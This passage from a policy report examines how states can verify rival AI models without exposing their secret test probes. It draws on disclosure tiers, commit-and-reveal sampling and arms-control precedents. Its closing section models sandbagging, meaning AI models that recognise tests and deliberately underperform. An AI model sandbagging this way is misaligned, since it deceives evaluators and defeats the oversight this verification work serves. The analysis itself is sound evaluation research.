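Disclosure can also help the developer repair the fault. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reports in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the Chinese model didn't refuse any of ten tasks from ExploitBench. In this public benchmark, models write attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's software. Z.ai can run the same ten tasks and train the next version to refuse them. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, but CAISI keeps those questions private, so Z.ai has to guess which ones its model should have refused. Neither repair will reach copies of the model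 that people have already downloaded.

### What the verifier loses

Once a probe is published, developers may train on it, so the verifier has to replace it and can no longer compare new models with old ones on the same task. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American testing institutes describe a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack. GLM-5.2 completed an average of 11 of the attack's 32 steps, Kimi K3 completed 17, and the most capable American models completed 28.5. If the institutes published the solution, they couldn't tell whether a later model that completed 25 steps was better at hacking or had been trained on the solution.

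Once the verifier discloses a reference answer, it can't withdraw it as it could a mistaken verdict, and it can't control who sees it. If it shows a probe to the tested state alone, that state may pass it to an ally or publish it to embarrass the verifier. If the verifier publishes the probe, criminals and terrorist groups can read it too.

If the model ran on the rival's computers, disclosure mainly reveals the reference answers and pass marks. If the verifier downloaded the model, the rival also sees the probes for the first time.

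### Grades of disclosure

The verifier can choose among several levels of disclosure. The table shows what each would mean for a set of probes that includes the honey cake.

| Grade | What the verifier shows | What others can check | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | "Above the agreed threshold" | Almost nothing | Very little |
| Summary | Subjects, number of tasks, method and scores | Whether the method makes sense | Some threat priorities |
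| Sample | A few complete probes | Whether those probes were fair | Reuse of those probes |
| All tasks | Every photograph and instruction | Whether the questions were fair | Reuse of the set, most threat priorities |
| Full set | Tasks, reference answers, pass marks and transcripts | The scoring as well | Everything above, and the recipe |

The verifier can also show more of the evidence to some audiences than to others. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) did this in November with a joint report on Chinese AI models that has public findings and a classified annex. This works well when the verifier's own officials most need the evidence. It works less well in a dispute over a verdict, because the tested state then needs the evidence most and is also the state the verifier most wants to keep it from.

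### Rules that companies use

AI companies face a milder version of this problem when they report on their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposes three tiers in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*:

- **Public:** the research question, the general method, the models tested, the main findings and the study's limitations. For a benchmark, the company should also publish an example question, with hazardous details such as the name of a virus removed.
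- **Trusted networks:** fully specified threat models, detailed methods and results, and elicitation methods. The recipients are government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers and similar partners.
- **Private:** specific weaknesses in a model, training data and private test sets. Only those who need this material to make a decision should see it, such as the model's developer or a national security agency.

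The tiers are flexible. A company would normally name the model it tested, but may withhold the name if the results would lead attackers to an especially vulnerable model. It can share a weakness more widely after repairing it, or after a fixed period such as 12 months. Many of the Forum's experts wanted to make elicitation methods public, but there wasn't enough agreement, so the Forum suggests publishing only general information, such as the number of hours spent.

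STREAM is a checklist for reports on tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposed it because such reports often contain too little information for outsiders to judge the tests' quality. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories, which cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, the elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Outsiders can also use it to judge existing reports, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) does with three companies' reports from the spring of that year.

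Rival states could borrow parts of both schemes. For example, a third government could use STREAM to notice that a verifier hadn't explained its grading. But a state may be tempted to test a rival's product too harshly, unlike a company, which is tempted to test its own too gently. A completed checklist is still the verifier's own account, so a government that suspects the verifier of lying will want to see the probes.

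The Forum's tiers fit rival states even less well. The private tier allows the developer to receive specific weaknesses, and even private test sets, because it may need to repair its model. If the developer belongs to the rival, the verifier would be sending its most sensitive material to the rival's country. Yet the same developer wouldn't receive the less sensitive threat models, because it would be outside the trusted networks.

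The Forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. If a model crosses a threshold, the company may keep most of the harmful details private and publish only the level of risk. This is reasonable for a company, which has little reason to exaggerate the danger of its own product. But a rival state will mostly dispute findings that its model is dangerous, and the Forum's approach provides the least evidence for those findings.

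Allies could be easier to satisfy. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) recommends that government AI safety institutes exchange findings about early signs of dangerous abilities, provided the recipient can protect them. Under such an arrangement, a verifier could show an ally the full set of probes, and the ally could publicly confirm the verdict. That might persuade governments that trust the ally, but probably not the tested state.

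### Commit and reveal

A verifier that discloses only a sample of its probes can pick the most reasonable ones and hide the rest. A method called commit and reveal makes this harder. Before the test, the verifier calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of each probe, including its reference answer and pass mark, and publishes the fingerprints. Nobody can practically reconstruct a probe from its fingerprint or write a different probe with the same fingerprint. When the verifier later discloses a probe, anyone can recalculate its fingerprint and check whether it matches the published one.

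A short file needs extra protection. If a file contained only "two-day rest", the rival could calculate fingerprints for thousands of baking terms until one matched. The verifier therefore adds a long random number to each file and reveals the number only when it opens the file.

The two states must also agree on how to choose the sample, because the verifier would pick its fairest probes and the tested state would pick the ones it most wanted to read. Each state can write down a secret number and publish the number's fingerprint. Once both fingerprints are published, the states reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which probes the verifier opens. Neither state can steer the choice, because each fixed its number before seeing the other's. The agreement should treat a refusal to reveal a number or open a chosen probe as a failed check.

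Suppose the verifier has committed to 200 probes and opens 20 at random. If 20 of the 200 are unfair, the first probe opened has a 180 in 200 chance of being fair, the next has a 179 in 199 chance, and so on. The chance that the sample misses every unfair probe is

180/200 × 179/199 × … × 161/181 ≈ 0.109,

or about 11%. Opening more probes makes a miss less likely, but leaves fewer secret ones for the next test.

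| Probes opened | Chance of missing all 20 unfair ones | Probes still secret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 190 |
| 20 | 11% | 180 |
| 40 | 0.9% | 160 |

If all 20 opened probes are fair, the tested state can conclude that most of the 180 sealed ones probably are too. If 27 or more of the original 200 were unfair, all 20 opened probes would be fair less than 5% of the time. But the state can't rule out a handful of unfair probes, because if there were five, a sample of 20 would miss them all 59% of the time.

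A handful of unfair probes matters only if the result was close. Suppose the agreed threshold is 100 successes and the model scores 160. Even if 27 of those came from unfair probes, the model would still have 133. If it scores 103, four unfair probes could have decided the verdict, and the sample would miss all four 65% of the time. The tested state would then have good reason to ask for a larger sample.

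The fingerprints show that the verifier didn't change the opened probes after committing to them, and they would expose any change to the others if it opened those later. They don't show that a probe was fair. The two states could disagree about whether an opened probe was fair, so they should agree on some rules beforehand. The fingerprints also don't prevent dishonest marking. To guard against that, the verifier should also commit to its mark for every transcript before anyone knows which probes it will have to open.

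A random draw might also select a probe that is too hazardous to publish. If ten of the 200 probes are that hazardous, a sample of 20 will include at least one of them about 66% of the time. The verifier could leave those ten out of the draw, but then a clean sample would provide no evidence about them. Alternatively, the two states could let a small group of inspectors read any hazardous probe that was drawn, if they could find inspectors they both trusted.

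Verifiers can use the same method to check a much simpler claim. In its May evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) said it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and hadn't picked them for their results, but it offered no proof. If it had published a fingerprint of the list before testing, outsiders could have checked the claim without learning anything about the tasks.

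### Evidence that a state can't afford to show

States face a similar problem with intelligence. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that states often want to expose another state's violation of international rules but hold back because showing the evidence would reveal its source and help the violator hide its activity better. If they withhold the evidence, however, other governments have little reason to believe the accusation.

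Carnegie and Carson's solution is an international organisation that can keep secrets. A state gives its evidence to the organisation, whose experts examine it and act on it without circulating it widely. In their main case, the International Atomic Energy Agency, they find that when the agency improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They also see a drawback: the organisation depends on what well-informed states choose to submit, which gives those states a subtle influence over its work.

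A similar body for AI could read all 200 probes and the transcripts, then announce whether it agreed with the verdict. The verifier wouldn't have to show the honey cake recipe to the rival or the public. But the verifier would have to trust the body's staff and computers, and the tested state would have to believe that the body wasn't just repeating the verifier's opinion. China and the United States have not announced any plan for such a body.

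AI tests have an advantage over much intelligence, such as an intercepted conversation, because another government may be able to repeat them. If the model is published, a third state could download it, write its own probes and reach its own verdict without seeing the verifier's probes. It would need expert staff, and few governments have many. Britain is one of the best equipped, with a testing institute that has nearly six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

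Britain and the United States jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber abilities, so two governments supported the published result. That is somewhat more convincing than one government's word, but weaker evidence than two separate tests would have been, because they are close allies and worked together.

### What the United States has published about Chinese models

CAISI published at least five assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, including the joint one on Kimi K3.

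| Models | Published | What CAISI disclosed | What it withheld or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Comparisons with American models across 19 benchmarks | Tasks from its private benchmarks |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Scores on eight named benchmarks, average censorship by language | The censorship questions |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Scores on nine benchmarks, statistical method, costs | Tasks from two non-public benchmarks |
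| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Scores, test settings, a description of each benchmark | Private programming, hijacking and safeguard tests |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Scores on a public benchmark and a simulated attack | Tasks from private benchmarks |

These summaries are detailed and draw heavily on public benchmarks. The GLM-5.2 report gives the fullest account of its method, including the hardware, the software scaffold and the limits on how much text the model could process. It also describes the private tests in general terms, such as a set of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, but doesn't reproduce the requests. Like BioTIER, the private biology test needs no reference answers, because it measures whether a model complies and how much detail it gives.

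CAISI also gave some evidence that it had treated GLM-5.2 fairly. It used Z.ai's recommended settings and, for mathematics, a prompt from Z.ai without which scores were 5–10% lower. It then reproduced the company's results on two public benchmarks. A verifier could do the same before running secret probes, to show that it had set the model up properly. This would reveal nothing about the probes, but it also wouldn't show that they were fair.

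The verdict on DeepSeek V4 Pro is harder to check. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI concluded that it was about eight months behind. On five science and mathematics benchmarks, the model scored between one point below and five points above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but on the two non-public benchmarks it scored 16 and 17 points below.

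DeepSeek may have prepared its model for well-known tests, which would justify keeping others secret. Alternatively, the non-public tests may have happened to suit American models. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true without seeing the tasks, though two facts favour the first explanation. An outside organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, wrote one of the two non-public tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro also trailed by 14 points on a set of hacking puzzles that CAISI describes as public, although CAISI estimated that score from part of the set.

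Public benchmarks also let outsiders spot inconsistencies. CAISI's July report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, while the joint assessment of Kimi K3 later that month gives the same model 24%. The assessment doesn't explain the difference, which is small and may come from a change in the test setup. Outside researchers can investigate by running ExploitBench themselves, which they couldn't do with a private benchmark.

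The assessment of Kimi K3 may also show how a testing arrangement limits which tests a verifier is willing to run. Moonshot released the model on 16 July but planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The two institutes reported their findings on 23 July and said they had run only selected tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They may have been reluctant to send private tasks to someone else's computers, but slow or unreliable access would also explain why they limited the tests.

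American officials didn't always present the results neutrally. When CAISI released its first DeepSeek evaluation in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a study of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". The Trump administration had ordered evaluations of Chinese models as part of its plan to stay ahead. Even if the scores were right, a Chinese official would have an obvious reason to question them and no way to inspect the private tasks.

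There is little sign that the Chinese government has replied directly to the test results. Its best-known responses concern distillation. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States* presents a translated denial as the government's first direct response to the accusation that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distillation. China may have seen less need to answer the evaluations because they mostly found its models behind American ones. It would have much more reason to demand the evidence if a Chinese model were found too dangerous to release.

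Independent experts in the United States have complained that the government discloses too little. In June 2026, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still appeared in July. The Associated Press reported that by November the centre, now called CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the AP that the government should explain decisions of such public consequence but wasn't doing so.

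CAISSI's partners still publish some results. Scale AI has publicly described DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the centre. It reported that the roughly 30 models it tested answered about half correctly, but it kept the data secret so that developers couldn't train on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

For cyber abilities, the June order goes further and classifies the process for deciding which models count as especially capable. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that this stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. But she objects that the public won't know where the threshold is or whether officials apply it consistently. Other governments would have the same problem if Washington used a classified test to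 support an accusation about a Chinese model, unless Washington chose to show them more.

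## Earlier cases in which verification meant revealing secrets

Long before AI, governments had to decide how much to reveal so that agreements could be verified. In some arms-control disputes, they withheld what they knew or could detect, which made the agreement harder to check. In others, they found something useful to share without revealing weapon secrets.

### Missile signals in SALT II

During a test flight, a ballistic missile radios measurements such as fuel flow and acceleration to its engineers. Anyone else with a suitable antenna can pick up these signals, called telemetry. The United States relied on telemetry from Soviet tests to check Soviet compliance with SALT II, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the two countries signed in 1979.

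The signals mattered because analysts could use them to calculate a missile's weight. If an engine pushes with two million newtons and the missile's instruments register an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared, the missile weighs 2,000,000/20, or 100,000 kilograms. An analyst can estimate the missile's launch weight and the load it can carry by repeating the calculation as the fuel burns off. SALT II allowed each side only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile, and a difference of more than 5% in launch weight or load could make a missile count as new.

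The Soviet Union had begun to encode some of its telemetry. According to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* (Robinson, 1979), a test used about 50 channels, and the Soviets applied a one-time code that was almost impossible to break. An American official told Robinson that a missile's range, launch weight and payload would be hard to calculate without the fuel-flow data. The United States therefore had good reason to demand that the fuel-flow channel stay unencoded. But if it had listed the channels it needed, the Soviets would have learned what it could intercept and how it used the information.

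The treaty banned only encoding that impeded verification, and it named no channels. In *Engineer Memoirs*, a US Army oral history, an American negotiator calls this a "Catch 22", saying that the Soviets promised not to encode information covered by the agreement's provisions but then refused to put what the Americans wanted into those provisions. The Americans had asked for a ban on all encryption. CIA director Stansfield Turner reportedly wanted a ban too, and warned the White House that without one he would have to tell the Senate how hard the treaty was to verify.

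Protesting a violation could also reveal which data the Americans needed. Suppose only one of the 50 channels mattered. The Soviets could encode half of them, see whether Washington protested, and then repeat the process with whichever half contained the channel. Six tests would be enough to find it. The United States could confuse them by protesting at random or staying silent, but either would weaken its enforcement of the treaty.

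Robinson's sources thought the Soviets were already adapting. They described a "tape bucket", a capsule that records the measurements on board, separates from the missile and parachutes to the ground, leaving less to intercept. One American weapons expert said the Soviets had been working on it since they discovered how much the United States depended on interception. The expert was unnamed, and this account of Soviet motives was published during a fierce debate over the treaty. The Soviet military also had other reasons to hide its test data.

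The vague wording didn't settle the dispute. In January 1984 the Reagan administration sent Congress a report alleging seven Soviet violations of arms agreements. Pike and Rich (1984), writing for the Federation of American Scientists, list encryption among the charges. Reagan abandoned SALT II in 1986, citing encoded telemetry and a second new type of missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Soviets said the missile was a permitted update of an old one, and outsiders needed telemetry to check that claim.

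The START treaty of 1991 instead banned encoding telemetry and using ejectable capsules, with some exceptions, and required each side to give the other its telemetry recordings within 50 days of a test flight. Because the United States now received nearly everything, it no longer had to say which measurements it wanted. In return, it had to hand over recordings from its own missiles. A verifier of AI models could likewise request all of a developer's test records to avoid revealing which few it needs, provided it would accept the same request from its rival.

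### Novichok and the chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, even one its drafters had never heard of. It also contains three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members have to declare and what inspectors routinely check. To put a chemical on a schedule, governments have to describe it well enough for others to recognise it, and a weapons maker can read that description too.

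Soviet chemists secretly developed the nerve agents known as Novichok during the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the programme, revealed its existence in 1992, but the agents didn't appear on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Fear of spreading knowledge about them was probably only one reason. Russia denied that the programme had existed, so it was unlikely to propose listing the agents, and any other government that proposed it would have revealed how much it knew.

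The secret was already less valuable by 2008, when Mirzayanov published a memoir containing what he said were the chemical structures. Readers couldn't be sure that he had remembered correctly or told the truth, so an official listing in the schedules would still have added information by showing that governments took the danger seriously. Similarly, a model's answer is more informative once the verifier has marked it correct.

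In March 2018 someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In April the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. It left the chemical's name and structure out of its public summary and put them in a classified report available to member states, including Russia.

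The members added Novichok agents to the strictest schedule in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020. Some new entries describe broad families of chemicals, so the list alone doesn't show which chemicals in a family would make effective weapons. It is hard to know whether any weapons programme learned something from the list, because the memoir and the Salisbury attack had already drawn so much attention to these agents.

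The Chemical Weapons Convention could ban Novichok without naming it because it defines chemical weapons by their purpose. An AI agreement could likewise forbid any model that gives substantial help with mass killing, without describing the methods. But this would only postpone the decision about what to reveal, because the verifier would still need specific tasks to test the model on, just as an inspector needs to know which chemical to look for.

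### Measuring each other's nuclear tests

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Analysts could estimate the size of a foreign test from its seismic waves, but they had to know how well the local rock transmitted those waves. Suppose seismic magnitude rises by 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, and the rock at a Soviet site makes an explosion register 0.3 higher than an equal one in Nevada. An American analyst who overlooked the difference would overestimate the yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, and mistake a legal 100-kiloton test for an illegal 250-kiloton one.

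The Reagan administration's 1984 report accused the Soviets of breaking this treaty too, though neither country had ratified it yet. Pike and Rich found it ironic that ratifying the treaty was the best way to resolve the question, since each side would then have to supply data about its tests.

The two governments took a more direct approach in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion on its territory, in Nevada in August and at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, in September. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder on the surface timed how quickly it shortened. In the same rock, an explosion eight times as powerful produces the same shock at twice the distance and after twice the time, so the timings show how powerful the bomb was.

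Each side had to open a secret test site and show the other its instruments, but neither had to show how its bomb worked. Sensors so close to a bomb might pick up stray electrical signals that reveal something about its design, so the procedures agreed in a 1990 protocol included safeguards against this. The treaty finally came into force in December 1990. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control.

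Visitors could still learn things their hosts may not have meant to reveal. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's Lop Nur test site in 1982. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Agnew told his hosts he was interested in geology. They let him take some pieces of drilled rock, which he gave to Los Alamos to analyse. His colleagues wanted to know how the ground there transmits seismic waves, because this could have helped the Americans measure Chinese explosions from abroad.

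### Cameras under the Open Skies Treaty

The Open Skies Treaty, signed in 1992, allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. It limited ordinary cameras to a resolution of 30 centimetres. At that resolution, a six-metre truck is about 20 pixels long, so an observer could count trucks or tanks but couldn't read a document or inspect a small component.

The observed country could examine the aircraft before the flight to check that it carried only the agreed sensors. Bucknall and colleagues note that it could also insist on supplying the aircraft. The sensors had to be commercially available, so a government could use them without revealing what its spy satellites could do. The observed country also had a right to copies of the pictures, which showed it exactly what the observer had seen.

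The United States already had better pictures from its satellites, so it gained less from the flights than allies without satellites did. But it could show other members pictures from the flights without exposing a secret source, which partly avoided what Carnegie and Carson call the disclosure dilemma. The flights began in 2002. The United States left the treaty in 2020, accusing Russia of restricting flights over some areas, and Russia left the following year. The limits on the sensors protected American and Russian secrets reasonably well, but they didn't keep the two countries in the treaty once relations broke down.

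### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union. Both countries benefited, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have started a war. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

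Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in his 2024 study *Keep Your Enemies Safer* that the complexity of a safety technology affects whether rivals can share it. A competent engineer can understand a simple lock from a short description and design his own version. A complex safety system takes much more explanation, and part of the knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by working together rather than by reading documents. The engineers have to spend time together discussing how the device fits into a particular warhead, which makes them much more likely to reveal something about the warhead itself.

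In the honey cake example, the state could easily tell its rival to put a combination lock on the recipe cupboard. It would be harder to explain an oven that won't bake a stolen recipe, because the oven would have to identify the dough, and explaining how it does that could reveal part of the recipe.

The design of a simple lock is also safe to share because the lock's security depends on keeping the code secret. A Soviet engineer who knew how an American four-digit lock worked would still have had 10,000 possible codes to try.

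China asked for similar help during Agnew's visit to Lop Nur. Hecker reports that Agnew passed the request on to Washington, where Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't allow it. This explanation is odd, because the treaty's ban on assistance doesn't cover a recognised nuclear power such as China. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues suspected that China might have obtained the technology from Russia instead.

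They also concluded that Chinese warheads probably lacked one-point safety. A weapon with this property won't produce a significant nuclear explosion if an accident detonates its conventional explosives at a single point. Engineers have to design it into the warhead and can't add it afterward, as they could a padlock. Ding's argument suggests why helping China with this would have been riskier than explaining an early PAL, even though the United States had an interest in preventing a Chinese accident.

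### What American and Chinese laboratories exchanged

Scientists from American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories visited each other for years before their governments approved a formal programme in 1994. The Chinese were remarkably open. In 1990 they showed Lop Nur and several weapons research sites to five Americans, although they knew that only two were full-fledged weapons scientists. The other three worked in foreign intelligence analysis.

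Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, led another delegation to China in October 1994. He says the discussions gave the Americans far more insight into the Chinese weapons establishment than ever before. They learned that some laboratories were quite primitive and that the Chinese wanted to conduct a few more nuclear tests before signing a ban. But the Chinese still kept secrets, including a nuclear test that same week, which Hecker didn't know about at the time. A later history describes the test as important for China's next generation of warheads.

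The Americans were more guarded. The Chinese had asked to visit the Nevada test site in return for the 1990 trip to Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy had refused earlier that year. The Chinese weapons laboratory proposed a list of joint subjects that included lasers, shock waves and computational physics. Hecker wanted to begin with scientific research in order to build trust, and he also wanted to include weapons safety. The State Department limited the initial programme to nonproliferation and nuclear safeguards, and officials from six agencies oversaw it.

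The laboratories mostly shared technologies for guarding and measuring nuclear material. In June 1998 they spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine these technologies into one system. A state can use this equipment to detect missing plutonium without revealing how to turn plutonium into a bomb. Hecker thinks the restrictions had a downside, because Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with Chinese weapons scientists. Years later, a former head of the Chinese weapons laboratory told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on securing nuclear materials and related activities.

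### The espionage controversy

The exchanges ended in a dispute over secrets that China had obtained by other means. In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had detailed information about the W88, an American submarine missile warhead, and some information about six other warheads. American investigators suspected a leak from the weapons laboratories. A congressional committee led by Christopher Cox concluded in 1999 that China had stolen design information about the most advanced American warheads. In March of that year *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos.

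Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American scientist at the laboratory. Prosecutors later charged him with moving restricted files to an insecure computer, but not with espionage. He spent months in solitary confinement and pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologized to him. Hecker considers Lee's security violations egregious, but says nobody has ever proved the claims of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

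Hecker ran the laboratory and promoted the exchanges, so he has an interest in defending them. But a government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah also distinguished between stolen secrets and scientific contacts. It found that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage, including at least basic design information about the W88, and that this information had probably sped up China's weapons development. It thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. It advised the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, since they might be valuable for safety and nonproliferation.

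The exchanges stopped anyway. American agencies and Congress discouraged contact, and China broke off relations with the laboratories for several years. When the two sides tried to resume the exchanges in 2003, a Chinese general asked for a letter saying the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The head of the American nuclear weapons agency got the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "mutually beneficial". Chinese weapons scientists felt that the Cox report had humiliated them, because many people in China now believed the scientists had stolen their achievements.

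Civilian cooperation partly recovered. American laboratories helped China protect radioactive materials near the venues of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, for example, but the weapons scientists mostly did not take part. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, says competition between the two countries has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. Experts still meet unofficially, most recently near Beijing in July 2026.

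An exchange of AI probes could end much the same way. If a Chinese model suddenly improved at hacking a year after a joint test, American politicians might blame the test, even if the developer had found the method on its own. If the two governments kept an agreed record of everything each side received, it would help an investigator rule out some accusations, but it might not persuade Congress.

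### How far the comparison with probes holds

A state can share a measuring cable or a nuclear weapon lock without sharing the design of a bomb, but a probe may itself contain the dangerous knowledge, such as a working cyberattack.

The comparison works better for some parts of an AI test than for others.

| Part of an AI test | Nearest earlier case | Important difference |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects of the probes | Telemetry channels | The United States could ask for every channel, but nobody can write a probe for every danger |
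| Reference answer | Description of a Novichok agent | The verifier can often keep the answer at home |
| Sealed machine | Cable and recorder at a nuclear test | The machine has to hold the verifier's secrets as well as the tested state's |
| Pass mark | The 150-kiloton limit | A developer can train a model to score just below the mark |

The telemetry dispute is the closest match for the problem of revealing threat priorities, because a verifier's request can show the other side what to hide.

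The nuclear test measurements are a good model for AI testing equipment. Each side could examine the other's cable and recorder because they contained no weapon secrets, just as two states could examine the program and hardware for a sealed AI test before loading anything secret. But the cable could measure a bomb of any design in suitable rock, while a probe measures only the ability it is designed to test.

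A state also can't make a bomb test less powerful for the inspectors without testing a smaller bomb. It could muffle the seismic waves by setting the bomb off in a large underground cavity, but scientists with access to the site have a good chance of noticing that. But if a developer makes its model sandbag, inspectors may find nothing unusual in the computer that runs it. Publishing the 150-kiloton limit therefore helped cheats much less than publishing a probe's pass mark could.

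Resolution limits, such as those on the Open Skies cameras, are harder to apply to a probe. A blurred photograph can still show the number of tanks, but if the verifier leaves the laboratory measurements out of the honey cake task, the model may fail because it lacks needed information. It is easier to limit the result, as a sealed test does.

Bucknall and colleagues consider verification mechanisms and shared protocols promising areas for cooperation between rivals. The two states could begin with an equivalent of the 1988 experiment. They would build a sealed testing machine together and try it on published models, using probes for a harmless subject such as bread. Each side could then attack the machine to see whether it could extract the other's probe recipe. If an attack succeeded, neither state would lose anything important.

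## Weighing the costs against the value of the verdict

A joint trial on a harmless topic, such as bread recipes, would carry almost no risk for the two states. With a probe for a dangerous capability, the verifier has to decide whether the verdict is worth what the rival may learn. Sharing is worthwhile when the gain from better detection exceeds the expected harm from exposure.

### The rule and a worked example

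The gain is the product of three numbers:

gain = chance that the model has the dangerous ability × added detection rate × loss that detection averts

Suppose the honey cake state thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival's model can reconstruct its recipe. If the model can, the state would notice 40% of the time without the secret probe, from its spies and from what ordinary users post online. With the probe it would notice 80% of the time, an increase of 40 percentage points. The state would lose 100 million euros in sales if every home baker had the recipe, but an early warning would let it save 60 million. The expected gain from the probe is therefore 0.3 × 0.4 × 60 million, or 7.2 million euros.

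The state can estimate the cost in a similar way:

cost = chance that the rival lacks the information × chance that someone then uses it to do harm × size of the harm

For the recipe, the state might put these at 50%, 40% and 15 million euros, for an expected cost of 3 million. For its elicitation method, it might put them at 50%, 50% and 4 million, which adds 1 million. The total is 4 million, so the state should share the probe. With the other numbers unchanged, sharing would break even at an added detection rate of about 0.22.

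These numbers are illustrative, and a government would find it very hard to estimate them for a real weapon. The example also assumes that the probe doesn't change the false-alarm rate. If it raised that rate by five percentage points, and each false alarm started a trade dispute that cost 20 million, the state would have to subtract 0.7 × 0.05 × 20, or 0.7 million, from the gain.

Detection usually averts less than the whole harm, because a warning may come too late. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) notes that if monitors detect a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning. If the rival's developer had already published the weights, the honey cake state might save only 10 million euros. The gain would then fall to 1.2 million euros, too little to justify sharing.

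A probe can satisfy the rule and still be the wrong choice, because the state may have another option that gives away less. The table also includes the ginger cake proxy, which has a lower detection rate but gives away much less.

| What the state shares | Added detection rate | Gain (million euros) | Cost (million euros) | Net gain (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
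| Ginger cake proxy | 0.25 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Honey cake probe | 0.4 | 7.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

If the state moves from the proxy to the real probe, it gains another 2.7 million euros but risks another 3.5 million. It should therefore use the proxy (the ginger cake), although the real probe (the honey cake) would also be better than nothing.

### What sandbagging does to the gain

Suppose the rival's model can often tell when it is being tested, and then bakes badly on purpose. The honey cake probe now detects the ability only 50% of the time. The added detection rate falls from 0.4 to 0.1, which reduces the gain from 7.2 million euros to 1.8 million. The cost stays at 4 million because the state would still expose just as much.

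Sandbagging also makes a reassuring verdict less informative. If the probe wrongly flags a harmless model 5% of the time, a verdict of "below the threshold" would normally lower the state's estimate of the probability that the model has the dangerous ability from 30% to about 8%. With sandbagging, the estimate falls only to about 18%.

But sandbagging can also make secret probes more valuable. Suppose the state's 40% detection rate came from public tests, and the developer then trained the model to fail those questions. Detection by public tests might drop to 10%, while the secret probe, which the developer has never seen, still detects the ability 80% of the time. The secret probe would then add 0.7 to the detection rate, for a gain of 12.6 million. Its value therefore depends on whether the model has learned to fail known questions or to recognise tests in general.

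In the American evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model did much worse relative to Claude Opus 4.6 on the two non-public benchmarks than on public ones in science and mathematics. This suggests that hidden tests help detect inflated scores, but a developer hiding a dangerous ability would want low scores.

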